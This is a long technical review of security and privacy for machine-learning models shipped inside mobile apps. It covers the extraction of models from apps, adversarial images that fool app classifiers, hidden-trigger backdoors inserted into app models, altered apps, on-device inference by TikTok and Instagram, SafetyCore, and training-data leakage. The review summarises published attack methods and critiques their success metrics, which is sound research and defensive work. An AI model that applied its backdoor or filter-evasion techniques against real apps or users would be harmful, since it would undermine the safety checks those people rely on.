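Many models in apps are free to download, so copying them may do no harm. If most unprotected models are of this kind, many developers of the 41% of apps with unprotected models may have no reason to protect them.

The objection applies strongly to simple counts of unprotected models. Of the 267 models that Huang, Hu and Chen recovered, only 79 (30%) might have been worth protecting. The rest were copies from Google's kit or near-copies of public models. The sample covers only image apps that use TensorFlow Lite, and the real share could be lower because the 79 may include copies of public models from other libraries.

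DeMistify's success rate also measures only how many models someone could use without permission, not how many of those were worth taking. The sample script that Ren and colleagues print calls Google's face detector, which any developer could already use for free. The success rate counts an app with that detector the same as one with an expensive commercial model.

The objection is much weaker for adapted models. Many models share a public design but have their own weights, and much of their value could come from the developer's data and training. A bank that has trained a network with a public design to recognise forged identity cards still has something to lose if someone takes the model.

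A developer or supplier who encrypts a model has already decided that it is worth hiding. Half of the models that Sun and colleagues extracted belonged to commercial suppliers, including models for recognising faces and identity cards and for checking that a live person is in front of the camera. The extraction rate for encrypted models is therefore a better guide to the harm from theft than the much larger number of models that anyone can copy, even though the rate is uncertain.

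## Testing whether models can be fooled or altered

Someone with a copy of an app's model can use it to find altered pictures that fool the app, or can alter the model itself. Researchers have tried both on models from real apps. For altered pictures, they report success rates from 6.5% to 100%. Most of that spread comes from differences in which models they tested and what they counted as success.

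### How a small change adds up

A model f gives the answer f(x) for a picture x. An adversarial example is the same picture with a small change δ that alters the answer:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The researcher sets the limit ε, usually low enough that a person won't notice the change. The bars stand for the size of the change, which the studies measure in two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A tester also has to confirm that f(x) was correct, because otherwise an ordinary mistake looks like a successful attack.

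Tiny changes can matter because a picture contains so many numbers. MobileNet's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights are all 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every number that has a negative one by the same amount:

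- chosen changes all push the total the same way: 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5;
- random changes of the same size mostly cancel out: √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004.

In a real network, the best direction to change each input number depends on the picture. The attacker finds it from the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each number rises. Training software calculates gradients by working backwards through the layers.

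### Attacking a model that only runs forwards

A TensorFlow Lite file holds the layers and the weights, but the framework gives no access to gradients. Quantization is a further obstacle. Rounding turns a smooth curve into steps, and on a step the gradient is zero. Researchers have got round this in several ways:

- *A similar public model.* Huang, Hu and Chen looked in Google's public library for the closest match to the app's model, computed the altered pictures on that, and then gave them to the app's model. This can work because networks that share weights tend to make the same mistakes.
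- *A stand-in.* The team behind *Smart App Attack* retrained the public model to separate one class, such as melanoma, from another. In a test on flower pictures, the stand-in fooled an adapted MobileNet with 36% of the pictures, against 14% for the public model as it was.
- *Queries.* Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, sent pictures to models that they couldn't open. They used the answers to estimate gradients or to train an imitation.
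- *A rebuilt model.* The researchers in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* converted the file back into a format that supports gradients.

Existing software could convert only 16 of the 244 app models in that last study. After the team added rules that undo the rounding of the weights and replace operations made for phones, 226 converted (92.6%). The other 18 contained custom or outdated operations. On nine classifiers, the accuracy of the rebuilt and original models differed by at most 1.4 points. Deng and colleagues had called this kind of conversion impossible in 2022, so attackers now have better access than the older studies assumed.

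The attacker must also prepare the picture as the app does. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, built a tool that extracts the app's code for preparing the picture and interpreting the model's output. In one of their examples, an object detector that expects 300 by 300 pixels gave wrong results on a 256 by 256 picture. Rebuilding the code and the model took a median of 17 seconds.

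### Five results that seem to disagree

| Study | Models tested | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Hu and Chen | 10, picked by hand, all based on MobileNet | At least one picture misread, with no visible change | 10 of 10 |
| *Smart App Attack* | Those of 53 apps with adapted public models | Altered pictures of a chosen class deceive the app | 38 of 53 apps (71.7%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 image models in TensorFlow formats | More than 60% of the output wrong, or a similar loss of quality | 56 of 100, or 78 with a larger change |
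| Deng and colleagues | 245 distinct models, nearly everything found | One method fools the model on 80% of pictures | 116 of 245 (47.35%) |
| *Investigating White-Box Attacks* | 9 classifiers with public test pictures | Share of correctly read pictures that change their answer | 0.6% to 100%, depending on model and size of change |

The perfect score in the first row overstates how often the attacks worked. Huang, Hu and Chen made 110 attempts on each model, using 11 methods on 10 pictures. A model that judges whether fruit has gone bad misread only 4 of its 110. Across all ten models, 23% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 7% when they computed the changes to the pictures on a public model chosen at random.

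They also found that models more similar to a public one were easier to fool, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Part of this correlation may come from pictures that the models misread even without alteration. The skin cancer model, the most similar of the ten, misread 3 of its 10 pictures under nearly every method computed on a random model, and also under the four weakest methods computed on the right one. The simplest explanation is that it misread those three pictures before anyone altered them. Subtracting each model's misreading rate under the random-model methods from its score lowers the correlation to about 0.76. More similar models are probably still easier to fool, but ten models are too few to say how strong the link is.

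For *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen started from 394 apps with TensorFlow Lite models. They set aside 280 that contained only Google's Mobile Vision kit, and of the remaining 114 they attacked the 53 whose models were adapted from public ones. They succeeded on 38, which is 72% of the apps attacked, 33% of the 114 and 10% of the 394. At least 10% of the 394 apps are therefore vulnerable, and the share could be higher because the other 341 were not attacked. Attacks failed for reasons such as a missing list of class names or too few pictures of a rare subject like prostate cancer, neither of which makes a model robust.

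The 100 models behind Wu and colleagues' figure of 56 failures cover ten kinds of task, and 62 of them redraw photographs in some style or sharpen them. These models don't assign labels, so the team measured how far each output picture departed from the one the model should have produced. Since only 38 models do other tasks, at least 18 of the 56 failures are retouching models, as are at least 40 of the 78 failures at the larger change. The totals give a dangerous failure, such as a lane detector missing the lane, the same weight as a nuisance, such as an ugly filter. The team tested each model on only 20 pictures.

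### Where the 6.53% comes from

Deng and colleagues reported that current methods could directly attack only 16 of 245 models (6.53%), and that their own approach raised this to 116. It is easy to read the lower figure as a sign that real models are robust. Their breakdown by type of access shows otherwise:

| What the team had to do | Models | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: standard attack software could use the model | 21 | 16 (76%) |
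| Work out how the app prepares its input | 156 | 80 (51%) |
| Take a decrypted copy from memory | 27 | 7 (26%) |
| Send pictures to the running app | 41 | 13 (32%) |

The 6.53% is the number of successes in the first row divided by the number of models in all four rows. It mostly measures how many models the attack software could handle without help, because attacks on those models usually succeeded.

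Even the 47.35% may be too low for image models. According to the paper, the team tested only image models, which made up 70% of the 960 files it had collected before removing copies. If the same share holds for the 245 distinct models, about 172 were image models and the rate among them is 67%. But the paper's table lists all 245 as tested, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

Encrypted models were harder to fool than open ones, but this is weak evidence that secrecy protects them. The team attacked many of the encrypted models with query-based methods, which usually succeed less often. Developers who encrypt their models may also build different kinds of models.

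Deng and colleagues also converted 20 models to quantized versions and found attacks 5 to 10% less successful on them. They concluded that quantization makes models more robust. However, the strongest of the six methods they tried, which depends less on exact gradients, became only 1 to 2% less successful. That suggests the rounding in quantization mostly hides the gradient from weaker methods, which would make it an unreliable defence.

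### The size of the change

The most quoted result of *Investigating White-Box Attacks* is a rise in attack success from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Both percentages are for one model, a general classifier of everyday objects. The table gives the median and range for all nine models, each attacked with the same method.

| Largest ℓ2 change | Computed on the rebuilt model | Computed on a similar public model |
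|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42% (0.6–89%) | 0.6% (0–5%) |
| 0.1 | 54% (15–96%) | 3% (0.2–20%) |
| 1.0 | 99.9% (96–100%) | 12% (2–41%) |

A rebuilt model has an advantage for every classifier at every size. At the smallest size, though, success depends almost entirely on the classifier, and four of the nine changed their answer on fewer than 3% of pictures.

Changes that small may also be impossible to deliver in an ordinary picture file, which stores each number as one of 256 evenly spaced values. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the step between values is 1/255, and an ℓ2 change of 0.01 can move at most six of the 150,528 numbers by a full step. Saving the picture would round away nearly all of the change. The 89% would then apply only to someone who can put numbers straight into the model, which on another person's phone requires already controlling the app. An ℓ2 change of 1.0,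 spread evenly, moves each number by about two thirds of a step, and much of that survives rounding.

Deng and colleagues allowed far larger changes, up to 16 steps for each colour value, which can reach an ℓ2 size of about 24 in a 224 by 224 picture. Yet they fooled fewer than half of the models, while the nine classifiers were almost completely fooled at a size of 1.0. The failed attacks were therefore probably due more often to missing gradients, unsuitable test pictures or wrongly guessed input formats than to models that would withstand a better attack.

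### Scoring the same data three ways

The definition of success can matter more than the attack. Two of the studies publish a rate for each model, so anyone can score their results again by the rules of the other studies:

| Rule for a fooled model | Huang, Hu and Chen (10 models) | White-box study, change of 0.01 (9 models) | Change of 0.1 | Change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one picture misread | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
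| More than 60% misread | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| At least 80% misread by one method | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The study that fooled every app under a looser rule fooled only one in ten under its strictest rule. A rate of "vulnerable apps" therefore means little unless it is reported with the rule, the size of the change and the list of models.

Testers should report the share of pictures that the model first gets right but gets wrong once they are altered, at several sizes of change. Random noise of the same size is a useful control, because a model that fails on random noise has an ordinary reliability problem. Before counting an altered picture as a successful attack, testers should save it as a normal file and check that it still fools the model after passing through the app's own input code. They should also try several attack methods, since a failed attack may only show that the method was weak.

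### From a picture file to the world

Most of these experiments altered image files. Apps often take pictures straight from the camera, and an attacker then has to change the object being photographed. The change must still fool the model at different distances and angles, in different light, and after the camera has processed the image.

| App | What the researchers achieved | Who supplies the picture in real use |
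|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer check | 47 of 50 melanoma pictures misread | The patient, with their own camera |
| Traffic sign reader | 38 of 50 stop sign pictures misread | A camera in the driver's car |
| Banknote reader for blind people | 28 of 50 pictures of a 500-rupee note misread | The user, pointing the phone at a note |
| Dash-cam app that reads traffic lights | 8 of 10 altered pictures misread, after 50,000 queries | A camera in the driver's car |
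| Filter for sexual images, in 19 social and video apps | A picture of a dog classed as sexual | Whoever sends the picture |

The first three rows come from *Smart App Attack* and the last two from Deng and colleagues. An attack on the skin cancer app seems unlikely outside the laboratory. The attacker would have to alter the patient's photo between the camera and the model, and anyone with that much control over the phone could change the advice on the screen instead.

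That app's ordinary code also made the model's wrong answer worse. In the paper's screenshot, the model's top answer for the altered melanoma image was "not recognized", at 66%, but the app told the user they had healthy skin. A developer could prevent this without changing the model, by having the app tell the user to take another picture or see a doctor.

The image filter is the most realistic case in the table, because the attacker sends the picture as a file and needs no access to the victim's phone. Deng and colleagues altered an innocent picture so that the filter flagged it. They suggest that a user could also alter a sexual image to get it past the filter, which would be more harmful. However, the company's server might run a second filter, and many services compress pictures in transit, which can remove part of the alteration.

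Wu and colleagues tried to fool models with physical objects. They designed a patterned tablecloth that made a hot dog recogniser classify a knife as a hot dog, raising its confidence from 0.6% to 97%. They also found positions on a road where strips of paper tape made a navigation app miss the lane or report the wrong lane type, and a printed background that cut a receipt reader's confidence from 99% to 10%. The lane result deserves the most attention because anyone can lay tape on a road. But these three demonstrations used only a few objects each, and they don't show how often the attacks would succeed on different roads, in different weather or on different phones. The harm also depends on what the app does with the model's output. If a navigation app only draws lanes on a screen, an error gives the driver bad information, but the driver can still see the road.

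### Models with a hidden trigger

An attacker can alter a model to add a backdoor. The model then works normally until a trigger, such as a particular sticker, appears in the picture, when it gives the answer the attacker chose. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) showed in *DeepPayload* that an attacker can do this without retraining the app's model, by adding a small second network beside it that detects the trigger. When the trigger is absent, the original model's answer passes through unchanged.

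The paper reports a success rate of 93.5%, but this is the accuracy of the small network, which also counts pictures where it correctly found no trigger. An attacker cares about how often the network detects a trigger that is present. On photographs from 30 users, it detected a warning icon on a phone screen 89% of the time, a face mask 73% and a hand-written sign 58%. The addition is hard to spot in use because, in tests on five well-known networks, it took less than 2 milliseconds per picture and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

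The team then put altered models into 116 Android apps from Google Play, and 54 (46.6%) ran normally afterwards. The other 62 failed for these reasons:

- 34 had protection against repackaging, such as a check of the app's signature while it runs;
- 18 contained a model that the software couldn't decode;
- 8 had models for sound, text or other unsupported inputs;
- 2 used an incompatible number format.

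Li, Hua and colleagues expect better software to overcome the last three, in which case up to 82 of the 116 apps (71%) would accept an altered model. Success here means that the app didn't crash, which is a much weaker result than showing that a trigger works in every app. The 54 apps include three finance apps with more than 10 million downloads each, as well as demonstration apps with about a thousand.

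*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* describes a different attack that leaves the network's structure unchanged. The researchers rebuild a trainable version of the model and retrain it on pictures that each contain a different invisible pattern. This requires more knowledge of the model, and they understood only 11 of the 89 models they recovered from 38,387 apps well enough to attack them. Those 11 recognise things such as rotten fruit, traffic signs, banknotes and pneumonia. The attack's success rate on them was on average 12.5 percentage points higher than that of DeepPayload's method.

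The comparison is probably unfair to DeepPayload, the older method. On two of the study's four standard networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, adding DeepPayload's network cut accuracy by about 36 points, while its inventors had measured a drop of about one point on the same two. The added network sits beside the original and doesn't touch its layers, so the paper's suggestion that it disrupts deeper networks can't be right. A likelier cause is input preparation, because ResNet50 and VGG16 usually take pixel values on a different scale from the other two networks, and a trigger detector trained on one scale would raise false alarms on the other. If so, the researchers made the same mistake that many ordinary apps make.

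On the same four networks, the new attack succeeded on 90 to 96% of pictures with the trigger and lowered accuracy on normal pictures by 2.7 to 8.8 percentage points. A developer could notice such a loss by comparing the shipped model's accuracy with the original's, but users probably wouldn't notice it.

An attacker can also change the code around a model instead of the model itself. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) interfered with how apps process data for their models, and report success in 261 of 320 apps that use ML Kit (81.56%). Apps that share a kit probably share much of this code, so one technique could work on many of them. The rate therefore shows how widely a weakness can spread among apps that use the same kit, and can't be generalized to apps with their own code.

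### Getting the altered model onto a phone

A modified app harms nobody until someone installs it. Without the developer's signing key, the attacker can't send it out as an update. The victim has to install it separately, for instance from a web page or another store, and the real app must not be on the phone under the same name. Even then, the modified app may refuse to run, as 34 of the 116 did. Fewer apps check the model file. Deng and colleagues found only three that verified their model's integrity before using it.

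Li, Hua and colleagues point out that when a model arrives after installation, an attacker could replace it during an unprotected download or change it in storage that other apps can reach. They didn't count the apps exposed in this way. A model in the app's private storage, where Firebase and Google Play put the models they deliver, is safe from other apps as long as the phone's system software is intact.

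Criminals already persuade people to install fake apps, and those who succeed can usually steal passwords with ordinary code. A backdoor in the model has the one advantage of being hard to find. Li, Hua and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs files through many virus scanners. No scanner flagged them, because the scanners examine code and the attack had not changed any.

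Altering an app is much easier on one's own phone, which matters if a company relies on the model's output. Li, Hua and colleagues altered a face login so that anyone holding a hand-written sign passed as the owner. A thief could use this on a stolen phone only after getting the altered app onto it. If the company's server accepts a message that the face matched, attackers using their own phones can forge that message without altering the model. If the server checks that the app is genuine, or compares the faces itself, altering the model on the phone isn't enough. Deng and colleagues expect checks on the app's integrity to push attackers towards altering pictures instead, which leaves the app intact.

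An attacker could avoid all these obstacles by planting a backdoor in a popular public model. Many apps ship public models or kits, so developers could pass the backdoor on to users in genuine apps, correctly signed and delivered by the official store. The experiments on apps didn't test this. They started from the finished package, whose signature shows who published the app but not where its model came from.

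## Judging what on-device models mean for privacy

Running a model on the phone protects privacy during inference, because a photo doesn't have to leave the phone to be analysed. Running it there doesn't restrict what the app does with the photo beforehand or with the model's output afterwards. An app can therefore invade its user's privacy without any attacker, while running a genuine model as its developer intended.

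### One photo and its ways off the phone

Suppose an app helps people with their paperwork. The user photographs a letter from a clinic, one model on the phone reads the text, another summarises it, and the app puts the appointment in the user's calendar. Neither model needs a server, but data can still leave the phone at several points:

| Point | What can leave | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The photo | The whole letter | The app, or a kit inside it, uploads the file, for example as a backup |
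| The result | The patient's name, the clinic, the date | The app sends the text or summary to its developer's server |
| Usage logs | Details of the phone, the app and the run | The kit reports to the company that made it |
| Cloud fallback | The photo or its text | The phone can't run the model, so the app asks a larger one on a server |
| Another app | The date and the clinic | The calendar app receives the appointment and copies it to its own server |

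Running a model on the device removes the need to upload each photo to a server for inference. This helps privacy, but an app with network access can still send anything it can read, including the model's output. That output is also easier to send than the photo, because a 200-character summary takes up about 200 bytes and a photo usually takes up millions.

The usage logs are the least visible of these. For ML Kit, which could read the letter, Google promises in its *Terms & Privacy* that the input and results stay on the phone and that it receives only measurements of performance and use. Google's more detailed list for developers includes the phone's make and model, the app's package name, the speed of each run, the size of the input and output, and any error codes. The package name can itself be revealing if the app is for people with a particular illness.

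Two entries on the list seem to conflict with the promise that no results leave the phone. The language identifier reports which languages it identified, and the barcode scanner, if the developer turns on automatic zoom, reports where in the picture it expects a barcode. Both are model outputs, though they are much less sensitive than the letter.

AICore has a similar gap. Google promises that features such as summarising run entirely on the phone and never send personal data to the cloud. The promise does not cover what the app does with the summary, and the app can send it anywhere.

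If a feature still works when a tester switches the phone to airplane mode, its model can run locally. But the app might still use the cloud when it has a connection, or upload the result later. To find out, the tester has to record what the app sends over a longer period and trace the model's output through the code.

### What TikTok and Instagram inferred

West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, followed the output of vision models in two of the most popular apps. They modified Android to record the functions an app called, with their inputs and outputs. They searched these records for machine-learning terms and for numbers between 0 and 1, the usual form of a model's scores. From each match, they traced the code back to the input picture and forward to where the app used or stored the result. They then fed test pictures to the apps and recorded the scores.

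Earlier tools that search code for known frameworks would have missed TikTok's model because it ran on a private framework owned by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and no Java code started it. While the camera was open, TikTok passed every frame to this model, even if the user had chosen no filter and recorded nothing. The model counted faces and estimated each person's age and sex, and the app wrote the estimates to an encrypted file on the phone.

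Instagram ran its model when the user picked a photo or recorded a video for a Reel (a short video post), before the user posted anything. The model scored each picture for 512 concepts, and the app kept the ten highest scores for further processing. Many of the concepts are harmless, such as "giraffe" and "cheeseburger", but others could hint at a person's religion, health or habits, including "crucifix", "khimar" (a Muslim head covering), "wheel chair", "firearm" and "bong".

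Local inference may have made this analysis more extensive. Jack West told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that processing on the phone saves money and lets companies use more data. The results are also easy to collect because they are small. At 4 bytes each, 512 scores take up about 2 KB, compared with 150 KB for the small picture that the model takes as input.

West and colleagues did not find out what either company used the results for, or whether the results left the phone. Possible uses include image effects, age checks, recommendations and advertising. Some of the code they found never ran, including TikTok's functions for judging beauty and facial expressions. Both apps also seemed to run fewer functions when the researchers' monitoring tool was attached, so the study could have missed some analysis. It covers one version of each app, and either company may have changed its models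 since.

### Errors by age, sex and race

The researchers tested TikTok's model by showing 44,903 pictures of faces on a screen in front of a phone in a dark room over two weeks. The pictures came from FairFace, a public collection labelled by age, sex and ethnicity. The model made its largest errors on young people. Its median estimate for children aged 0 to 2 was 13 years, and the median for every younger age group was above the group's true range. Estimates became accurate at around 40.

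If TikTok used this model to keep out children under 13, at least half of the pictures of babies and toddlers would get through. TikTok's chief executive had spoken to the US Congress about comparing users' stated ages with their videos, but the study doesn't show that the company used this model to do so.

The model was least certain about sex for Black people and most certain for East and Southeast Asian people. It estimated the ages of Asian children more accurately than those of other children. The paper shows the distribution of scores but gives no error rate for each group, so the size of the differences between groups is hard to state. The set-up may also have contributed to these differences, because a camera pointed at a bright screen in a dark room may record dark and light skin differently than it does in daylight.

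For Instagram, the researchers generated faces with features such as glasses and braids and checked most of the pictures by hand. They measured the percentage chance that the model scores a picture with the feature higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Feature | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Asian women, 78% | White men, 94% |
| Sunglasses | Indian women, 82% | White men, 96% |
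| Long hair | White women, 65% | Black women, 83% |
| Beard | Asian men, 68% | Asian women, 83% |
| Braids | Indian women, 15% | White men, 84% |

No group had the highest figure for every feature, though White men and Black women each had it for four of the ten tested. The test pictures are part of the problem, because there could be a figure for beards on Asian women only if the generator drew some with beards. The 15% for braids means the model ranked most of those pictures the wrong way round, which may be due to odd or scarce pictures as much as to a fault in the model. The results are good evidence that accuracy varied between groups, but weaker evidence of how it varied on real photos.

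The researchers also replaced the background of each generated face with plain grey and looked for concepts unrelated to the face. "Great wall of china" scored highest for Asian women and "nudity" for White men. They included any concept that averaged more than 0.15 out of 1 for at least one group, so these labels may seldom have been among the ten that Instagram kept. If they were, and the company used them, a user could have been falsely labelled because of their sex or race.

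### What users made of it

In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) let 21 social media users try the same two models on themselves. Before the demonstration, only 11 thought an app might analyse a photo when the user merely opened it. Participants disliked TikTok's model because it ran without any action from them, and Instagram's because it extracted so much information.

Knowing that the processing was local reassured only some participants. Of the 11 who commented on this, five said it would change their attitude and six said it would not, mostly because they didn't trust the companies to leave the results on the phone. Two weeks after the last interview, 8 of the 17 people who answered a follow-up survey said they had changed their behaviour. The participants came from one university's mailing list and most had a postgraduate degree, so the proportions may not hold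 for other users. The researchers also told participants that they didn't know what the models were for, which may have encouraged suspicion.

### What Google Play requires developers to declare

Users can't see a model running, so they depend on what the developer discloses. Every app in Google's store has a "Data safety" section, which the store fills from a form that the developer completes. For this form, Google defines collecting data as sending it off the phone. Applied to the clinic letter, the rules give these results:

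| What the app does | Must the developer declare it? | Does the store page show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the photo on the phone and sends nothing | No | No |
| Sends the summary to the developer's server and keeps it there | Yes | Yes |
| Sends the photo to a server that holds it in memory only for that request | Yes | No |
| Includes a kit that sends usage logs to its maker | Yes | Yes |
| Passes the appointment to another app on the phone | Yes, unless the user asked for it or agreed to it | Yes, if declared |

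The third row matters most for judging local inference. An app that keeps every photo on the phone can have the same store page as one that sends every photo to a server for brief processing, so users who prefer local processing can't use the page to find it. Under the fourth row, an app that does all its work locally with ML Kit still has to declare the kit's logs, so it may look less private than the app that sends photos away.

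The form covers some inferences. A developer who collects photos and uses them to infer people's ethnicity must declare both photos and ethnicity. But estimates of age and sex, like those in TikTok's encrypted file, need no declaration as long as they stay on the phone. Developers can therefore infer any trait locally without declaring it on the form, although privacy laws and other store rules may still apply.

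Google reviews the forms but says the review isn't designed to verify them, because only the developer knows everything the app does with data. Google can block or remove apps when it finds a false declaration. System services don't need a form.

### What a language model can infer from a phone

Android's permission prompts have a similar gap. Users decide whether an app may read their photos or contacts without being told what it could learn from them. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See to show people what this access can reveal. It collected each participant's contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos, and used language models to draw conclusions from them.

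The models ran on university servers, so this was not a test of on-device inference. One had 70 billion weights and the other, used for photos, had 90 billion. Even at 4 bits per weight, the smaller would take up 35 GB, more than 13 times the size of the Gemma model that some phones can run. A small model would probably draw fewer correct conclusions. But an app with a local model could go through every photo on the phone at no cost to the developer, while Priva-See had to choose ten and finish within about three minutes. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

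The app chose its ten photos to be revealing. It preferred screenshots, favourites, pictures taken far from home, and folders with names such as "private". Each of the 465 participants then saw five conclusions about themselves, about 2,325 in all, and rated their accuracy:

- accurate: 48.8%;
- somewhat accurate: 16.7%;
- neither: 3.6%;
- somewhat or extremely inaccurate: 30.9%.

About one in twelve conclusions concerned a medical condition. One participant confirmed that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took the drug that the model named. Another conclusion gave a car insurance policy number. Many conclusions concerned people who had not given consent, such as a participant's children or friends. Wrong conclusions often came from assuming that someone in a rich neighbourhood was rich.

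The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the study didn't show participants conclusions written for somebody else as a comparison. People may accept a vague statement, such as one about living in a suburb, because it fits so many of them. Radway and colleagues compare their result with an average of 24.4% for data brokers, but that figure is for guessing age group and gender, which is a different task. The specific conclusions are better evidence, because nobody could guess a policy number.

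After using the app, participants were less comfortable giving apps access to each of the four kinds of data, especially photos. About half (52%) said they would change how they grant access, and 28% said they would not. They had just seen an unsettling demonstration, so they may not follow through, and they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, possibly those who worry most about privacy.

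Radway and colleagues recommend that phones tell users what an app could infer before they grant it access. They also suggest that the phone run a local model over new photos and point out sensitive ones, such as a medical bill. This would use on-device inference to protect the user, but the phone would also examine every new photo.

### SafetyCore and the objection to being scanned

Android already has a service of this kind, SafetyCore, which classifies images only when an app requests it. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that contain nudity and to warn users before they view or send one. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the classification runs only on the phone, and neither the content nor the result goes to Google. Google explains in *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* that the warnings are off by default for adults and on for teenagers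 and supervised children. Teenagers can turn them off, but supervised children can't.

In early 2025, many users discovered that SafetyCore had been installed on their phones without notice. It did not appear in the ordinary app menu. Android Authority noted that Google had announced the warnings without mentioning that a separate app would do the classifying. Malwarebytes objected in *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) that people use encrypted messaging so that only the sender and receiver see a picture. MSPoweruser reported in *Google explains why SafetyCore is "secretly" installed on your Android phones* that SafetyCore had a rating of 2.2 stars from more than 50,000 reviews.

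Google told The Hacker News (2025) that users control SafetyCore and that it classifies content only through an optional feature. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, broadly supported Google. In a statement that Rossmann Group reproduces, they said SafetyCore doesn't report anything to Google or anyone else, but they regretted that Google had not published its code.

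These objections are more about consent than about where data goes. If Google's account is correct, SafetyCore doesn't send pictures off the phone, and no published evidence contradicts that. But users can't easily check this, and Google could change the service with an update. Supervised children also can't opt out, so the claim that "users are in control" is true only of adults and teenagers.

The classifier is weak protection against people who want to get a picture past it. *Breaking SafetyCore* concluded that such people can defeat a safety model that ships to every phone, so nobody should rely on it alone. The warnings can still help users who want them, since those users have no reason to evade the check.

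More apps may soon use the service. Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) reports unfinished code that connects SafetyCore to Android's photo picker, the screen where users choose pictures for an app. It is not yet clear whether the app would learn the result or whether only the user would see a warning. If the app learns the result, it gains new sensitive information, even though the classification ran on the device.

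### Android's on-device AI seal

An assistant that combines a person's messages, calendar and photos is a much larger target for attackers than an app that handles one picture. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) announced Google's response in October, the Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal. It puts personal data and the software that works on it into a protected virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated inside the phone. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, isolates the virtual machine from Android. Google designed AISeal so that an attacker who takes over Android still can't read the data inside.

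In Google's design, the virtual machine can hold an encrypted database of personal context, AI models, and assistants that use both. If the user asks about tomorrow's schedule, the assistant searches the database and runs the model inside the protected area. Controls on outgoing data are meant to let only the final answer return to Android.

According to the announcement, running models through AICore inside the isolated environment is planned but not yet available. The hypervisor has a SESIP Level 5 security certificate, which Google describes as a first for software of this kind in consumer electronics. The certificate is good evidence that the hypervisor isolates data securely, but it doesn't cover the assistants and databases inside that environment.

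The design has other limits. Messages and photos usually pass through the ordinary system before they reach the protected area, and the answer appears on a screen that the ordinary system controls, so an attacker who already controls Android could presumably read both. The protected area should still help secure the accumulated record, which would be the most valuable thing to steal. It does not stop an ordinary app from running its own model elsewhere on the phone and uploading the result.

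Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* lists the AI seal as a feature of Android 17, so phones with older versions probably lack it. It also describes the seal as complementing Private AI Compute, Google's protected cloud service. Some requests may therefore leave the phone, and the user has to trust the protection both on the phone and in the cloud.

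Isolation also doesn't settle whether the assistant should have the data. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that hardware isolation doesn't remove the conflict between AI features and private messaging. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, announced that the messaging app Signal would restrict assistants built into phones from reading its screen, on Android wherever it can detect the attempt. In Signal's view, the harm occurs when the assistant reads the message, even if the phone protects the copy well.

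### Whether a model can reveal its training data

On-device inference protects the privacy of people who use a model, but not of people whose data trained it, because anyone who has the app can study the weights.

A model can contain traces of its training data, but usually not copies of all of it. The card reader Daredevil has 861,242 weights of 2 bytes each and learned from 2.5 million pictures, many of them synthetic:

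861,242 × 2 / 2,500,000 ≈ 0.7 bytes per picture

It can't store most of those pictures in any form. By contrast, the largest MobileNet, adapted to 1,000 photos of patients' skin, has 16.9 MB of weights, or about 17 KB per photo, which is enough for a small thumbnail of each. The model doesn't necessarily store the photos, but its size doesn't prevent it from doing so. Someone who has a photo can also test whether the model is unusually confident about it, which would suggest that the photo was in the training data. For a skin cancer model, this could reveal that a person was a patient.

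The clearest evidence that models leak their training data comes from language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, as many as one of the language models that apps now run on phones.

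An app that ships a public language model unchanged adds little to this risk, because anyone can already download the model. The risk is greater when a developer has trained the model further on customers' messages or medical records. The surveys that recovered thousands of models from apps did not test them for leaks, so they can't show how many shipped models leak. A developer who discovers a leak after release can replace the model, but can't recall the copies already on phones and in archives such as AndroZoo.

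## Choosing protections and counting their cost

A developer can try to prevent anyone from copying a model, prove after a theft that a copy is theirs, or design the app so that a copy does little harm. Most protections only try to prevent copying. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences deal with theft, compared with only a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers were about altered inputs, which no defence paper addressed. A developer who hides a model well therefore still has to test how easily altered inputs fool it.

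| Protection | Aim | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | Prevent a copy | Reading the model from memory while the app runs | Small for small models |
| Obfuscating the model | Prevent a copy | Watching the framework while it runs | About 1% more time, 20% more memory, 3–60 MB more storage |
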